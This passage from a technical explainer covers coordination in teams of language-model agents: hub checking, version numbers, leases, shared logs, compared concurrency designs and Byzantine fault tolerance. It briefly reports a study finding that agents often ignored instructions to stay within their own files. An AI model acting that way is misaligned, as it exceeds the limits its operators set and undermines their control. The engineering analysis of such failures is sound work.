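A simple model shows how much an orchestrator can gain by checking. Suppose five agents each do one part of a job, each has a 5% chance of making an error, and any error that remains ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Now send all the work through a hub that finds and repairs four errors in five. The chance that an agent's error survives drops to 1%, and the team fails with probability

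1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. The five-part job is then about as reliable as one unchecked part.

The hub can make mistakes too. If it spoils 2% of the results it combines, the team's failure rate rises to nearly 7%. And if the hub stops working, the whole team stops, as when a content filter shut down the orchestrator in the Magentic-One runs.

If all five agents always erred together, the team would fail only 5% of the time even without a hub, because one error ruins the result and four more make it no worse. But if the shared errors come from a mistake in the hub's own instructions, the hub will probably not notice it, so checking would bring little improvement. The hub should therefore compare the work with evidence from outside the team, such as a test or the user's original request.

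Checking also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised teams averaged 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

### Refusing outdated writes

A hub checks finished work, but a harness can stop some conflicts as they happen. The simplest rule is to give each file or other resource a single writer. This prevents overwriting only if the harness enforces it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) found that agents often ignored instructions to stay within their own files. The rule also doesn't prevent agents from relying on outdated reads. In the canary case, the two agents never wrote to the same object, but the result was still wrong.

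Version numbers let several agents write to the same file. Each file has a number that goes up by one with every change, and an agent must give the number of the version it read when it writes.

| Step | Action | Result | File version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B read a settings file | Both see version 7 | 7 |
| 2 | A saves a longer time limit, based on version 7 | Accepted | 8 |
| 3 | B saves a new server address, based on version 7 | Refused | 8 |
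| 4 | B reads version 8 and adds the address to it | Accepted | 9 |

Without the check, step 3 would have restored the old time limit without anyone noticing.

B can also go wrong by relying on a different file that has changed. Suppose B reads a pricing function and then writes an invoice program that calls it. If A changes the inputs the function requires in the meantime, B's program will break, even though no other agent has edited it. Liu and colleagues' system, STORM, therefore refuses a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. It returns the changes so that the agent can revise its work at once.

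In tests of STORM on Commit0-Lite, agents filled in missing code in 16 software libraries. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM teams with up to four programming agents passed an average of 82.5% of the tests in each library. Teams that worked on separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the single agent did slightly better than STORM on this average, though STORM passed more tests in total. The Claude STORM team cost more than four times as much as the single agent, judging by the reported cost per point.

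Raising STORM's limit from two to eight agents improved its average from 71% to 87%, whereas CooperBench's teams got worse as they grew. STORM's agents see one another's changes right away, and a manager divides the work, runs the tests and can reassign failed parts. CooperBench's agents see only one another's messages until the final merge. The tasks differ too, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters most.

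### What version checks miss

A version check on individual files would not have caught the canary conflict. When B created the canary, the service it had read was still unchanged, so B's write was valid. When A made its repairs, nobody had changed the three services on its list. To catch the conflict, the harness would have had to keep a version number for the list of services and increase it when B added the canary. A's repair would then have failed, and A would have found the canary when it listed the services again.

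The harness also has to track what each agent has read. S-Bus infers this from an agent's network traffic, but Lyu and colleagues report that it couldn't detect 74% of the reads in a test on software repairs. An agent that searches a whole repository with one shell command may rely on any of the files in it.

An agent that only reads can also pass on a decision based on outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote a support ticket and another read it and sent a decision to a further agent. The system checked for conflicts only when an agent wrote something. In 3 of 100 sessions, the first agent revised the ticket after the second had read it, and the outdated decision went through unchecked. If the system treated a decision sent to another agent as a write, it would check those decisions too.

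### Leases and shared logs

A lease gives one agent the sole right to change a resource for a limited time. If the agent crashes, the lease runs out and others can continue. But an agent that is slow and still running can write after its lease has run out. Suppose agent A gets a 60-second lease on a file, then waits 90 seconds for its model. After 60 seconds, agent B gets the next lease and edits the file. At 90 seconds, A writes its now outdated version.

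To prevent this, the harness can number the leases. If B has already written under lease 34, the file store refuses a write from A under lease 33 because the number is lower. Lease length remains a compromise, since model calls vary so much in duration. A short lease often expires during normal work, and a long one keeps the other agents waiting after a crash.

Agents can instead share an event log, which records every change in a single order and never alters old entries. Each agent works out the current state by reading the entries in order. Two agents that have read up to entry 40 have the same facts, and an agent that stopped at entry 35 can tell that it is behind. Since each observation has its own entry number, agents can also avoid counting it twice.

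The log doesn't give the agents common knowledge, because A can't be sure that B has read the latest entry. It can also spread errors. If an agent records a folder that was never created, every agent that relies on the log will believe the folder exists. A change that nobody records, such as a person editing a file directly, makes all their estimates wrong in the same way.

### Comparing the designs on live tasks

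Lyu and colleagues compared five designs on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half cluster maintenance. They chose each pair so that the two agents would conflict. They ran each pair ten times with each design, and counted a result as correct if it matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

| Design | Speed compared with one at a time | Main drawback |
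|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.0 | Saves no time |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | Only 13% of runs were correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93 | 1.83 times as many tokens |
| Notification | 1.4 | An agent misjudged a notice in 5% of runs |

With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it has finished. Language-model agents tend to read widely at the start, so two agents soon each need to change something the other has reserved. Both then wait forever unless the system undoes one agent's work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* avoids this by dropping an operation if its lock isn't available, and recommends doing so when wasting a model call is worse than losing the contribution.

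The restart design lets both agents continue and restarts one if something it read has changed. Restarting wastes little time for a database operation that lasts milliseconds, but an agent may lose minutes of work.

Notification, the researchers' own design, relies on the agent to decide whether a change matters. The system first gives the agents a fixed order. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the later agent receives a notice and repairs only the affected part of its work. Notices never go the other way, because two agents could otherwise keep revising in response to each other. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system reverses them and applies them again. It holds back actions it can't reverse, such as payments, until all earlier agents have finished.

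In the canary case, B was notified that A had repaired the service, and B then corrected the canary with a single command. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one at a time, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with a restart. Without coordination, it took 31.8 seconds but gave the wrong result.

These tests involved only two agents at a time. Because Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that cause conflicts, the 13% success rate without coordination doesn't apply to ordinary work. Their design also requires every tool to provide a way to reverse its changes where possible, and to declare what it reads and changes, since an undeclared effect would produce no notice.

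### When an agent tells its colleagues different things

The designs above assume that agents receive consistent information from a shared store. If they communicate only by direct messages, a faulty agent may tell one agent to use version 1 and another to use version 2. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The standard examples involve traitors, but a confused agent can cause the same problem.

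Three agents can't reliably handle one such fault. Suppose A tells B to use version 1, and C tells B that A told it to use version 2. Either A gave contradictory instructions or C misreported its instruction, and B can't tell which.

Four agents can coordinate even if one of them is faulty. Suppose A is faulty and tells B and C to use version 1 but D to use version 2. B, C and D then tell one another what they heard. Each has two reports of version 1 and one of version 2, so all three choose version 1 by majority. If D is faulty instead, B and C each hear A's instruction from A and from each other, so they follow it whatever D reports.

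In general, reaching agreement despite f faulty agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents, or four for one fault and seven for two. A majority vote needs only 2f + 1, or three for one fault, if a reliable program collects the votes. The larger number is needed when agents can't prove what others told them. Digital signatures provide that proof and can reduce the number if messages arrive within a known time.

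The guarantee also holds only if at most f agents are faulty. If each of four agents independently has a 5% chance of a fault, two or more are faulty in about 1.4% of cases. The figure is higher if their faults are correlated. The agents can also agree on a wrong answer.

Most teams of language-model agents run inside one harness, which can write each message to a shared log so that every agent sees the same text. The log makes contradictory messages easy to detect and reduces the number of agents needed for an ordinary majority vote.
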